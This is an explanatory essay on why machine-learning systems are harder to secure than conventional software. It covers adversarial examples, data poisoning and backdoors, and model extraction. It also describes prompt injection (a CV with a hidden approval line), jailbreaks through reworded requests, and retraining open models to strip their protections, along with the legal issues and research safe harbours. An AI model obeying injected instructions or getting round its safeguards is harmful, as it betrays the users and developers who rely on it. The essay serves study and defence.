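# Why machine-learning systems are harder to defend against adversaries than conventional software

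## What is being compared, and what exactly is the argument?

Machine learning is a way of making software in which a computer works out from examples how to turn an input into an answer. Programmers write the learning procedure, but the examples determine most of the program's behaviour. In conventional software, people write that behaviour as explicit instructions. Attackers target both kinds, and engineers have spent decades learning to protect the conventional kind. Adversarial machine learning, which studies attacks on the way models learn from data, is a younger field. Several of the researchers and government agencies working in it argue that a system with a learned component is harder to secure than one without.

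*Hacking AI* (Lohn, 2020), a primer for policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, demonstrates this kind of attack on a common image classifier, a model that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of categories. The classifier labeled a photograph of Georgetown's Healy Hall "castle" with 85.8% confidence, a sensible guess because its list had no category for schools or universities. Lohn then used a program to change many pixels very slightly. A human would struggle to tell the new picture from the original, but the classifier labeled it "triceratops" with 99.9% confidence.

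Lohn made many versions of the attack in one afternoon, none longer than 20 lines of code, and each ran in about a second. He also had a large advantage, an exact copy of the model he was attacking. He wrote that without the copy, the doctored picture would still have a good chance of fooling other classifiers, but making them label it "triceratops" in particular would be harder. So the demonstration shows that the weakness exists and that someone with the model can find it quickly, but it is poor evidence about how easily a stranger could fool a live system.

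The classifier's program did its arithmetic correctly on both pictures. A security engineer will notice that nobody stole a password, broke into a server or found a mistake in the code.

### How engineers secure ordinary programs

Security work on conventional software starts from a specification, an often informal account of what the program should and should not do. A login page, for example, should admit users who give the right password and nobody else. If some strange input lets an outsider in, the program has departed from its specification. An engineer can usually find the lines responsible and rewrite them. The fix is then released as a patch, which blocks that way in once users install it.

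Public records of vulnerabilities follow the same pattern. *Vulnerabilities* (2022), a page in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) vulnerability database, defines the vulnerabilities it lists as weaknesses in the logic of software or hardware that harm confidentiality, integrity or availability when exploited. Confidentiality means that secrets stay secret, integrity that data and behaviour stay as they should be, and availability that the service keeps running for the people who need it. Engineers usually respond by changing the code, though they sometimes change the specification or remove a feature. Each entry has an identifier and applies to particular versions of particular code, so a hospital's IT department can check whether it runs an affected version, update it, and consider the problem fixed.

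*Thinking about the security of AI systems*, an August 2023 post by Martin R for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes an example of this cycle. In March 2023, researchers found a critical fault in MLflow, a tool teams use to manage machine-learning projects. The fault let a remote attacker read any file on the machine running the MLflow server. A fix followed quickly, and from then on a user's safety depended on installing it. Although MLflow handles learned models, it is itself conventional code, and the conventional remedy of patching worked.

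In practice, software specifications have gaps, patches introduce new faults, and many users never update. The routine still rests on an understanding of the software. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Releases New AI Security Guidance* quotes Kate S, then the NCSC's data science research lead, as saying that software security "relies on understanding how a component or system works". An owner who understands a component can test it, find its vulnerabilities, and then mitigate or accept them. She said this is hard with machine learning, because a model's internal logic comes from data and it is often difficult or impossible to explain fully why the model does what it does.

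### What a model is and where it sits

A model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, its parameters. A small model has a few of them and the largest have hundreds of billions. Write $x$ for the input, $\theta$ for all the parameters together, and $f_\theta(x)$ for the answer. In the commonest form of training, developers collect examples $(x_1, y_1), \dots, (x_n, y_n)$, each an input paired with the answer they want, and a computer searches for parameters that make the total error small:

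$$\min_\theta \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{error}\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

For an image classifier, $x$ is a picture and $y$ a category. For a large language model, the kind behind chatbots, $x$ is the text so far and $y$ the next fragment of text. Developers then use the model on new inputs, sometimes with its parameters frozen and sometimes while training continues.

The formula does not describe a castle. Training favors any pattern in the examples that lowers the error, and as Lohn points out, it cannot distinguish the patterns the developers wanted from the ones they did not. The sum also covers only the training examples, so the formula leaves open how the function behaves on a picture unlike any of them, such as one an attacker has doctored. The closest thing to a specification is therefore a set of examples and the hope that the model will extend them sensibly.

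A model rarely works alone; it is usually part of a system that includes databases, servers, software libraries, user accounts and employees. In Lohn's example of a self-driving car, one model might read the video, another might read the laser or radar signal, and a third might combine them into a decision that a human driver may be able to overrule. The NCSC's *Machine learning principles*, guidance for people who build such systems, also treats the model as one component among many and advises designers to work out what happens to the whole system if the model fails.

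A machine-learning system has nearly everything a conventional system has, with the same weaknesses, plus a model. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's catalogue of attacks and defences, makes the same point by leaving ordinary cyberattacks on AI platforms to existing catalogues. Digital Watch's *UK NCSC publishes framework on adversarial attacks against AI systems* summarises a paper in which the NCSC attributes a larger attack surface (the places where an attacker can try something) to machine learning than to traditional software. But any extra component enlarges the attack surface. The more important claim is that a learned component is hard to secure by the usual routine of specifying correct behaviour, finding flaws and patching them.

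There is also rarely conventional software that can do the same job. For example, nobody has a good hand-written program for telling castles from monasteries in photographs. Calling machine learning "harder to defend" means comparing what a defender can promise about two kinds of component. Whether the learned component is worth using anyway is a separate question.

### What attackers want, and what the attacks are called

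The goals of confidentiality, integrity and availability also apply to models, though the emphasis changes somewhat. Smith and Ingram (2025), of Sandia National Laboratories, contrast an intruder's usual aims, such as gaining higher privileges on a machine or moving through a network, with those of someone attacking an AI component's output. Such an attacker might want to slow the system down, overwhelm its operators with false alarms or make it less accurate.

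*Evasion* is the Healy Hall attack. The attacker designs an input, called an *adversarial example*, that makes the finished model err, without changing the model itself. In some settings no human sees the input, so it need not be subtle and can even be random squiggles.

*Data poisoning* happens earlier, when the attacker plants material in the data the model will learn from. In Lohn's hypothetical example, a malware author first circulates harmless programs that resemble the malware, so that a machine-learning antivirus product learns to treat the resemblance as a sign of safety. Some poisoning installs a *backdoor*, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, so the owner may never see it in ordinary use.

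*Model extraction* means copying a model's behaviour by recording its answers to many queries. According to Lohn, a few hundred or a few thousand observations can be enough to learn how some models work. The owner loses a trade secret, and the attacker gains a private copy for preparing other attacks, the same advantage Lohn had with Healy Hall.

Two more attacks became prominent with language models. *Prompt injection* places text in material that a language model reads, and the model follows that text as an instruction. David C's NCSC post of December 2025, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the example of a recruitment system that scores CVs, where a candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it. The damage grows when the model is part of an *agent*, a language model connected to tools, so that its output causes actions such as sending mail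 or running code. A *jailbreak* is a user's input that makes a model produce what its developer trained it to refuse. Vassilev and colleagues observe that when developers began adding protections against misuse, those protections became a new target.

Usage varies between sources. In 2023, Martin R used "prompt injection" for any user input designed to make a model behave in an unintended way, which includes jailbreaks, and the NCSC principles list prompt injection as a form of evasion. The narrower senses are more useful here because they identify the victim. In a jailbreak the user is working against the developer, whereas in the CV case the user is an innocent recruiter and the attacker may never have touched the system.

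### The argument in three premises

Stripped down, the argument runs as follows.

1. Attackers choose their methods freely. They can steal credentials, bribe an insider, open false accounts or send a model any input they like, and one method that works is enough.
2. Learned models have weaknesses that nobody can fully list or remove.
3. The defender commits first and the attacker responds. A company releases a model with its protections in place, and the attacker studies both before choosing what to do.

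Therefore anyone who plans the security of a machine-learning system must assume that some attacks will succeed.

An attacker who acts "freely" accepts no legal, ethical or experimental limits on method, but still has limited money, skills and access to systems. A teenager and a foreign intelligence service may both be willing to break the law, yet differ greatly in what they can do. Security planners therefore write a *threat model*, a description of what an attacker wants, knows and can do, before they judge any defence.

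Attackers on conventional software can also choose their method freely and move last, so those two premises show only that security is hard in general. The comparison depends on the claim about weaknesses, and mostly on whether defenders can remove them. Programmers cannot list every bug in a large conventional program either, but they can usually remove a bug once someone has found it, whereas retraining a model may leave the weakness, or a similar one, in place.

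Some of the support for that claim is weaker than it looks. Vassilev and colleagues note that widely used learning algorithms lack information-theoretic security proofs, the strongest kind, and that researchers have begun to publish impossibility results for some common protections. They describe most protections as "empirical and limited in nature". Developers adopt them because they seem to work, and a new attack may defeat them. But Vassilev and colleagues are comparing machine learning with cryptography, the field of computing where proofs are most established. Hardly any ordinary business software has a security proof either. For a comparison with conventional software, the impossibility results are better evidence than the missing proofs, and so would be a record of defences that failed once attackers had studied them.

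The conclusion is also limited to some attacks and some parts of a system. An attack that fools a model can still fail against the system that uses it. Lohn discusses a well-known attack in which a sticker causes a car's vision model to misclassify a stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit sign. The error harms nobody unless the car then drives into a busy junction, and it may well not do so if it also has laser sensors, a map of intersections and a view of other cars stopping.

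The NCSC tells builders of machine-learning systems that nobody can ever guarantee complete security against attackers, and the same is true of a payroll database. A sceptic could therefore say that the argument adds nothing, because security planners already assume breaches. It adds something only if it justifies a different expectation for models. The owner of the payroll database can hope to fix each vulnerability as it is found. If the argument is right, the owner of a model should expect to keep running it with known vulnerabilities, and should decide in advance what a fooled model will be allowed to access or change.

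### An early statement, from December 2020

Lohn's primer, written before ChatGPT and before anyone had coined the term "prompt injection", already contains much of this. He offered four findings. First, machine learning brings new vulnerabilities, which policymakers should weigh against its benefits case by case. Second, new defences may give only a short-term advantage, because defenders appeared to be losing a repeated contest with attackers, and retraining a model takes more resources than finding a new attack on it. Third, robustness is most likely to come from the design of the whole system, with redundant components and room for human intervention. Fourth, the United States would often lose more than it gained by using such attacks.

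The third finding is almost word for word the conclusion of the argument, that defenders should assume attackers "will successfully compromise some parts of machine learning systems". Lohn did not conclude that people should stop using machine learning. He thought an attacker would gain little from attacking a film recommender, while national security systems face adversaries with the money and motive to attack them.

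His evidence came largely from image classifiers and similar models. Official guidance has changed little on the central point, despite five years of enormous investment since then. Vassilev and colleagues were still describing limited, empirical protections in March 2025. Nine months later, David C told security teams to treat prompt injection as a residual risk, one that remains after all chosen defences are in place, and to be wary of any product that claims to stop it.

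### "Harder to defend" and "more often attacked"

Lohn also predicted that attacks of the kinds he described on machine-learning systems would likely become common, because attackers have often exploited vulnerabilities in conventional systems. That prediction could be wrong even if the argument about defence is right.

Machine-learning models can be harder to defend than conventional software even when attackers mostly get in through the conventional software around them. In an interview for BCS, the British professional body for computing, the NCSC's technical director for security of AI research told Grant Powell that it is unrealistic to test every capability or vulnerability of an AI system as one would with traditional software. She also said that most recent incidents described as "AI supply chain attacks" had been very traditional software compromises. An attacker who can get in through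 a badly maintained software package has no reason to attack the model, however fragile it is.

The two claims also need different evidence. Testing whether models are hard to defend requires experiments in which capable people attack a defence that they have had time to study. Measuring how often models are attacked requires incident records, which are hard to interpret. Few incidents might be recorded because models are sturdy, because attackers have easier ways in, or because the victims never noticed. Even a large number might only reflect popular products and careless owners.

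## Which limits do researchers place on attackers that real attackers ignore?

Most experiments on defending image classifiers have used the same set of rules. The attacker receives a randomly chosen picture that the model already labels correctly, may change it only slightly, and wins if the model then mislabels it. Lohn's Healy Hall attack roughly fits these rules. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) found these "standard rules", stated or implied, in well over fifty papers on defences.

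"Slightly" has an exact meaning here. As before, $x$ is the picture and $y$ its correct label. Write $\delta$ for the change and $L$ for the model's error. The attacker looks for

$$\delta_{adv} = \underset{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon}{\arg\max}\; L(x+\delta,\, y)$$

which is the most damaging change whose size is at most $\epsilon$. One common way to measure size is to take the largest change to any single pixel. With $\epsilon = 8/255$, a typical value, no pixel may move by more than 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. Researchers then report how often the worst change they can find fools the model, averaged over many pictures.

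The limit made the problem measurable because the right answer is known in advance. A picture of a castle that has changed this little is still a picture of a castle, so nobody has to inspect thousands of doctored images, and researchers can compare two defences by a single number. Gilmer and colleagues, who include Goodfellow, recount that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy proposed this as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, hoping its solutions would carry over to other problems, but mostly they did not. Measurement still proved difficult, because finding the worst change is computationally intractable in general, and a defence can look strong only because the search for attacks was weak.

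### Five sets of inputs

Gilmer and colleagues classify attackers by *action space*, the set of inputs they are free to use, and ask which real systems match each action space.

The strictest limit is the *indistinguishable perturbation*, where the attacker starts from a random input and must alter it without a human being able to tell the difference. The usual example is a stop sign doctored more subtly than the one Lohn discussed. But someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product whose attackers would need to be this subtle and found none. Subtlety can still help an attacker, for instance by delaying detection.

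With a *content-preserving perturbation*, the attacker also starts from a given input but may change it in any way that keeps the content. Suppose a pirate wants to stream a pay-per-view boxing match past an automated copyright detector. The pirate can crop the video, add a large border or re-film it from a television screen. Viewers will notice the changes but tolerate them because they want to watch the match for free.

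A *non-suspicious input* can be anything that looks real to a human. Gilmer and colleagues imagine a group of people banned from a building where cameras check faces against a blacklist. Guards make sure that every visitor's face is visible, but they do not know who is banned. Any member of the group can try to get in, wearing any disguise that passes for an ordinary face. Measuring how far the disguise departs from the person's real face makes little sense, because the guards never saw the real face.

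A *content-constrained input* only has to carry its payload. Spam must deliver its advertisement, and malware must still run. Malware authors can write whatever works, so they have no reason to pick an existing malicious program at random and change a few bytes.

Finally, an *unconstrained input* is anything the attacker can produce. A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone that uses face recognition can hold any object up to the camera, and nobody is there to find it suspicious.

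Gilmer and colleagues admit that these are sketches, and as of 2018 they had found no case for the tightest set. The sets also overlap untidily. For example, a cropped video of a boxing match keeps its content but looks obviously doctored. Still, none of the last four cases limits the attacker to a tiny change.

### What a proof about small changes leaves out

The strongest defences under the standard rules come with certified robustness, a mathematical guarantee that no change within a stated limit alters a model's answer. If $F(x)$ is the model's answer, the guarantee for a given picture $x$ is that

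$$\|x - x'\|_p \le \epsilon \;\Rightarrow\; F(x') = F(x)$$

for every picture $x'$. This holds against any method of attack, including ones nobody has invented yet, as long as the attacker stays within $\epsilon$. Outside it there is no guarantee. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is hard to see, but for most pictures it counts as a large change, because so many pixels take on a neighbour's value. Cropping and re-filming are larger still. A spam message written from scratch has no original $x$ to measure from.

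Nobody had yet broken the leading defence for a standard set of handwritten digits within the limit it was designed for when Gilmer and colleagues tested it. When they changed only the background, leaving the digits readable, the defence failed every time. A cruder attack, which needed no access to the model's parameters or training data, found an error after a median of six queries.

The limits that researchers can certify are also small. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) tests its method on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. The method gives provably correct answers on 65% of test pictures when each pixel value may change by up to 2 steps out of 255. At 8 steps the figure falls to 36%, while a rival method in the same comparison reaches 40%. The model with the 36% result also mislabels 46% of unaltered pictures.

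That last number matters because an attacker can send ordinary pictures until the system gets one wrong. Gilmer and colleagues call this the *test set attack*, and many of the defences they reviewed make it easier by raising the ordinary error rate. Goodfellow disagrees within the paper, arguing that for security the number of errors usually matters less than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them, and use them against several models. Which view fits depends on the attacker. A phone thief needs one error that works reliably, while a troll flooding a social network with banned images benefits from every percentage point added to the error rate.

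A certificate can even be misleading. In *Breaking certified defenses*, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) altered pictures by more than the certified limit but kept them looking natural. The classifiers mislabeled the pictures and still issued certificates. These were technically correct, since no small further change would have altered the answer, but the answer was already wrong. On CIFAR-10, the altered pictures had larger certified limits on average than the originals, though on ImageNet, a harder set of photographs, this happened in only one of three settings. A classifier that gave every picture the same label could certify them all. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025), a critique of certified defences, makes the general point that a certificate doesn't show that an answer is right or that the input hasn't been tampered with.

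Testing models against small changes is still useful, although passing is far from enough to show that a model is secure. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede that such tests match real threats poorly, but argue that a model that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against attackers with fewer restrictions.

### Evidence from a deployed product

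Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, a team from Microsoft Research and the University of Washington, had full access to deployed machine-learning systems with millions of users. In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020), they concluded that the adversarial examples researchers study most are "not a significant concern for real-world deployments". Most of the relevant attackers cannot edit the pixels that reach a model and must instead put something in front of a camera, but they don't have to keep their changes small. The team judged much cruder attacks more likely and just as hard to stop.

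Many of the vulnerabilities were in the hand-written logic that combined the outputs of several models. For example, if one model failed to stop an invalid input, later models would process data they were never meant to handle. Making each model more accurate would not have fixed these flaws.

Evtimov and colleagues want researchers to treat attacks on machine learning as a problem of systems security, a field with long experience of building acceptable systems from components that include insecure ones. Defenders in that field usually try to raise the attacker's *work factor*, the effort an attack takes, until the attack is no longer worth the effort. The team's own attacks seldom worked the first time, even when the team knew every component and parameter of the system. Defenders can exploit this by building systems that stop answering after several wrong inputs, or that take input from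 a camera instead of accepting uploaded files. In video, the team's doctored objects fooled the model in some frames but not others, and a defender could treat that inconsistency as a warning.

This is expert testimony without a named product or a count of attacks, so it cannot show how common these flaws are. The remedies for them are also incomplete. Ordinary software can often reject malformed input by a fixed rule, but nobody has a simple rule for identifying an invalid photograph, and the models that teams train to screen inputs are brittle too.

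### Four kinds of limit

The word "unconstrained" can mislead, because Gilmer's unconstrained attacker is free only in the choice of input. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, separate limits on the input from limits on knowledge and on computational effort. Attackers can therefore be limited in their inputs, their knowledge and their resources, which include computing power, money, time and skill. A fourth limit is the requirement to act lawfully.

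| Limit | Standard research game | Boxing pirate | Phone thief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | A tiny change to a random picture | Any change that leaves the match watchable | Anything that fits in front of the camera |
| Knowledge and access | Often a complete copy of the model | No copy, but can see which streams survive | The phone, perhaps not the model's inner workings |
| Resources | A research team's computers and expertise | Effort that one night's stream can repay | Effort that the phone and its data can repay |
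| Lawful conduct | Stays within the law | Already breaks copyright law | Already a thief |

Real attackers can escape some of the limits placed on researchers and still face others. Pirates and thieves ignore the law and have fewer limits on input than researchers do, but they may know far less about the model.

Researchers studying attacks on language models nearly always let the attacker type anything. Schwinn and colleagues reported in early 2025 that even attackers with this freedom needed considerable manual effort to break models, because automated attacks on text were still weak. Someone who downloads an openly released model also has unrestricted access to it and can retrain it to remove its protections, but still needs the hardware and expertise to do so.

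### Why the game needs some limit

Carlini and colleagues defend limits in principle. An attacker without limits could alter the model's parameters directly, sabotage the software that feeds it data, or swap a picture of a cat for a picture of a dog. No defence against adversarial examples can stop that, so there would be nothing to study. Stating a threat model also makes claims about a defence testable. Other researchers can try to disprove "no change of this size fools this classifier more than 10% of the time", but "this classifier is secure" is either untestable or trivially false. They add that an attack outside the stated limits may be useful research, but does not break the defence, because its designers never claimed it would stop such an attack.

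Gilmer and colleagues agree that a useful game needs meaningful restrictions on attackers, but they object to the restriction researchers chose and to papers that present the result as security.

Research on language models suggests what happens when attackers are no longer limited to small changes. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a paper on attacks against these models, argues that progress has become harder to define, achieve and measure. The limit made sense for pictures, because a large change to a picture could change its correct label. A jailbreak is a failure whatever the user typed, so there is no original input to stay close to. The paper recommends studying narrow, well-defined problems for scientific work and using open-ended attacks to show that a real danger exists.

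They also give the opposing view, that researchers have finally moved from toy problems to the real one. Some evidence supports this view. Schwinn and colleagues, who also favour simpler problems, acknowledge that plain rewording of harmful requests was enough to jailbreak most leading models, and that people found this weakness after automated attacks had missed it. Research on a narrowly defined problem would probably have missed it too. Limits chosen for convenience are reasonable in a laboratory, as long as nobody treats the resulting score as a measure of safety.

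### Which limits may a defender assume?

A defender can rely on limits that the attacker's own goal places on inputs. For example, a pirated broadcast of a match must stay watchable, and malware must still run. A defender can also rely on limits that the equipment enforces, as when a depth sensor makes a flat photograph of a face useless. Neither the attacker's goal nor the equipment supports the assumption that an attacker will make only small changes.

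Researchers disagree more about how much an attacker should be assumed to know. Carlini and colleagues follow Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the attacker knows how it works. They accept a secret only if the defender can easily replace it and an attacker cannot work it out by querying the system. Unlike a password, a trained model hardly meets these conditions, because replacing it means training another and an attacker can use queries to build an approximate copy, which is called model extraction. Yet Evtimov and colleagues found that designers preferred to keep their systems obscure, and acknowledge that publishing a model's parameters makes stronger attacks possible. Keeping a model secret may delay attackers, but its defenses should still work if they learn its details.

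Gilmer and colleagues warn against the opposite mistake of assuming that an attacker knows everything. A social network might ban an account the first time it uploads a prohibited image, which would leave its owner very few attempts. This limit holds only to the extent that the network can stop the same person from opening another account. The ban makes each attempt take more effort but does not set a maximum number of attempts.

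Defenders should therefore assume that attackers will find the resources they need if the reward is large enough. According to Gilmer and colleagues, companies often deploy machine-learning malware detectors knowing that a determined attacker can fool them, and use them where few attackers have much reason to try. That is defensible while the reward for an attack stays low, but the company has to reconsider when it rises. The one limit defenders cannot assume at all is that attackers will obey the law, although the researchers who test the defence still must.

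## How does the law bind attackers and defenders differently?

An attacker who breaks the law can invalidate assumptions that might otherwise be safe in a threat model. For example, an outsider who steals the file of a model's parameters, or *weights*, does not need model extraction. The table lists five illegal methods and the assumption that each one invalidates.

| Illegal means | Assumption that fails |
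|---|---|
| Stolen passwords or access keys | The person using an account is the customer who opened it, so the owner can identify and ban an abuser |
| False accounts | One person has one account, so a limit on the account is a limit on the person |
| A bribed or planted insider | Everyone with inside access is on the defender's side |
| Theft of model weights | The attacker can only send inputs and read answers |
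| Intrusion into a data store | A poisoner can only add material from outside |

Stealing a model's weights helps an attacker most. Like Lohn in the Healy Hall example, the thief has an exact copy of the model and can search it for weaknesses on private machines, out of the owner's sight. False accounts help partly by allowing many more attempts. An intruder in a data store can delete and relabel records, while an outsider can often only publish something and hope that a developer collects it.

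### Keys, accounts and an insider

In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia over stolen access to its AI services. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) names four of them and alleges that their group, which the company calls Storm-2139, collected customer credentials that had been exposed in public sources. Members allegedly used these to enter accounts with several AI services, changed what the services would do, and resold access with instructions for making sexual images of celebrities. According to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), the defendants produced thousands of harmful images. Three of the alleged customers apparently made nothing that broke the content rules.

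These are a plaintiff's allegations, not a court's findings. If they are true, the attackers first stole keys in an ordinary theft and only then needed a way around the model's protections, and banning the accounts would have cut off the victims, who were paying customers.

The largest reported case of false accounts concerns model extraction. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese AI companies of training their own models on answers from its Claude models. Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of fewer than 700 per account. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies allegedly went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 false accounts at once and mixed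 the extraction with other customers' requests. New accounts replaced those that Anthropic banned, and when Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and it used the same post to argue for restrictions on exporting chips to China. TechInformed reported that none of the three had responded publicly when its article appeared. Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, is also a normal technique, and Anthropic says AI companies routinely apply it to their own models. Fortune (2026) therefore questioned where illicit extraction ends and standard industry practice begins. The breaches Anthropic named were of its terms of service and regional restrictions.

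In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he uploaded more than two thousand confidential pages to a personal cloud account over about a year, while he was setting up an AI company in China. The secrets concerned Google's chips, its networking hardware and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer. The case shows how much a trusted employee can take, but the department mentions no bribe and no stolen model weights, so it is not an example of an attacker obtaining a finished model.

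### Hacking, as the law defines it

The main US law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1984, forbids people to enter or damage a computer without authorisation, or to exceed the authorisation they have. It fits the theft of keys well but fits many attacks on models badly, because the attacker can log in as an ordinary customer and type inputs to the model.

Siva Kumar, Albert and colleagues (2018), in *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning*, examined how the law applies to different attacks. If an attacker intercepts a model during download and alters the file, the violation looks straightforward. Data poisoning is less certain. Researchers had shown that poisoned health records could change the recommended dose for a tenth of patients by 359%, and a prosecutor could argue that the records were "code" that damaged the model. The argument is weaker when a system is meant to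 learn from whatever the public sends it, because someone must then decide when harmless inputs became malicious and when the model became damaged. A doctored cheque that fools a bank's image reader might also count as damaging code, and so might stickers on a stop sign that fool a car, since the car contains a computer.

Terms of service can fill some of these gaps. Siva Kumar and colleagues noted that some courts had treated breaching a website's terms as exceeding authorised access, though this was controversial. *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) has since weakened that view. The Supreme Court held that people exceed their authorised access when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not when they misuse information they were entitled to obtain. The court did not decide whether a contract alone can put something off limits.

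Lawyers, security specialists and machine-learning researchers discussed the problem at a workshop in July 2022. In the resulting report, *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, Musser, Spring and colleagues (2023) advised against amending the anti-hacking laws for the time being. They agreed that many attacks on models need no unauthorised access. But the Act defines damage as any impairment to the integrity or availability of data or a system, and they thought other laws probably covered malicious attacks already. They also warned that a new crime of "AI hacking" might catch harmless behaviour, because it is hard to distinguish an attack on face recognition from wearing sunglasses. Siva Kumar was one of the workshop's organisers, so the two analyses are not fully independent.

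### Copying a model, and getting round its protections

Copyright protects the way a program is written but not its function, so rebuilding a model from its recorded answers probably doesn't infringe copyright, according to Siva Kumar and colleagues. Trade secret law might help an owner who took reasonable precautions. A contract that forbids extraction binds only the people who agreed to it, so it may be useless against a stranger who receives the copy. When researchers demonstrated model extraction in 2016, one affected company replied that intellectual property law was a deterrent even if stealing a model were easy. Siva Kumar and colleagues considered that an unproven assumption.

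Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids people to circumvent technical measures that control access to protected works. Researchers asked for an exemption to test AI systems. The US Copyright Office's *Recommendation of the Register of Copyrights* (2024) opposed it, largely because the researchers did not appear to need one. Breaking a login system would count as circumvention, but opening a new account after a ban would not, since most district courts have held that entering valid credentials is not circumvention, even without permission to use them. Jailbreaks probably fall outside the section too, because the model processes them like any other prompt and an almost endless variety of prompts passes the filters anyway.

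The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, another US agency, partly disagreed. It thought a jailbreak that extracts a model's hidden instructions would be circumvention. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, the Hacking Policy Council, an industry group that had asked for clarification, was still pleased with the reasoning.

The same reading helps attackers. If a researcher who opens a second account circumvents nothing, a competitor who opens 24,000 accounts probably doesn't either. Microsoft has a similar difficulty with its section 1201 claim in the Storm-2139 case, because a stolen key is still a valid key. Its claim of unauthorised access under the anti-hacking law looks stronger.

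Companies that deploy models also have legal duties, but these are vague. Musser and colleagues found that hardly any US cases end in a clear ruling on liability for security failures, even for conventional software. They thought the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, could pursue a company that advertised its model as robust when it had foreseeable weaknesses.

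### What testing can cost a researcher

Losing an account may end the project of an academic whose work depends on access to a model, whereas a criminal who loses an account opens another.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found that leading AI companies' terms of service prohibited much of the testing that had exposed jailbreaks and other weaknesses. It reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was showing that its image generator reproduced copyrighted material. Lost subscriptions can add up to hundreds of dollars, and a company may also block the user's credit card and email address.

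The fear of suspension also affects what researchers study. Longpre and colleagues described researchers who might choose milder attacks over dangerous ones, or share a serious finding only with close contacts. Much research concentrated on Meta's Llama models, which anyone can download and attack on their own computers, and on OpenAI's, where enforcement was often lax. The public record of weaknesses could therefore be least complete for the models that researchers are most likely to be punished for testing.

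Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence comes from informal discussions among people who did the research anyway. The US Copyright Office was unimpressed. It found no specific example of research that section 1201 had stopped, and it listed several papers by researchers who had tested jailbreaks on leading chatbots without apparent trouble. The artist had opened two more accounts and finished the project. The office did accept some evidence that account controls hamper research. One team left Baidu's chatbot Ernie out of its main study partly because repeated jailbreak attempts led to suspension.

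The lack of examples is weaker evidence than it seems, because research that someone was too nervous to start produces no paper. Still, the record suggests that researchers have more to fear from a suspended account than from a lawsuit, and changing the law would not by itself restore suspended accounts.

### Promises not to punish

Longpre and colleagues therefore proposed two voluntary commitments. In a *legal safe harbour*, a company promises not to sue researchers who follow its rules for reporting vulnerabilities. Researchers would have to leave other people's data alone, report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. In a *technical safe harbour*, the company promises to make reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts, and to restore any that it suspended wrongly. Several companies already protected research on traditional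 security flaws, such as those that let attackers break into accounts, but Meta and Anthropic kept the sole right to decide who was acting in good faith. OpenAI extended its protection to research on model vulnerabilities after seeing a draft of the proposal.

A company can waive only its own right to sue. In some places, generating certain kinds of images is a crime whatever the purpose, and a developer cannot exempt anyone from those laws. The Justice Department announced in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research, and Longpre and colleagues wanted governments to give similar guidance for AI.

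Over 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting a safe harbour in March 2024, according to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI. Leading companies had promised at the White House in July 2023 to encourage outsiders to find and report flaws. Almost a year after that promise, the Federation of American Scientists judged that few had kept it.

HackerOne (2026), which runs vulnerability-reporting programmes for other firms, published a standard safe harbour for AI research that its customers can adopt. Adopters agree to treat good-faith testing as authorised, to refrain from legal action and to grant limited exemptions from their terms of service. The commitment covers only systems they own or control, so a shop whose chatbot runs on another company's model may be unable to authorise tests of that model. The announcement does not mention suspended accounts. *Frontier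 AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of leading AI companies, recommends protection against both lawsuits and suspensions, and notes that developers can offer it by contract before any legislation passes.

Protecting accounts is the harder promise to keep, because the company has to tell researchers from attackers. Longpre and colleagues suggested that universities or non-profit bodies could vet applicants and take responsibility for misuse. But Anthropic lists security research programmes, educational accounts and start-up accounts among the routes most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts, and it has tightened its checks on all three. Making access easier for researchers also helps attackers who pose as them, while stricter checks will most affect researchers without institutional backing.

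### Does the law hold attackers back?

Attackers do face legal penalties, at least when someone can find them. Ding faces up to 15 years in prison for each count of espionage and up to 10 for each count of theft. In the Storm-2139 case, the court let Microsoft seize a website central to the operation. Members began speculating about who would be named, and some wrote to Microsoft's lawyers to blame other members. Others published the lawyers' personal details. Microsoft calls the deterrent effect powerful but gives no figures for stolen access before and after the seizure.

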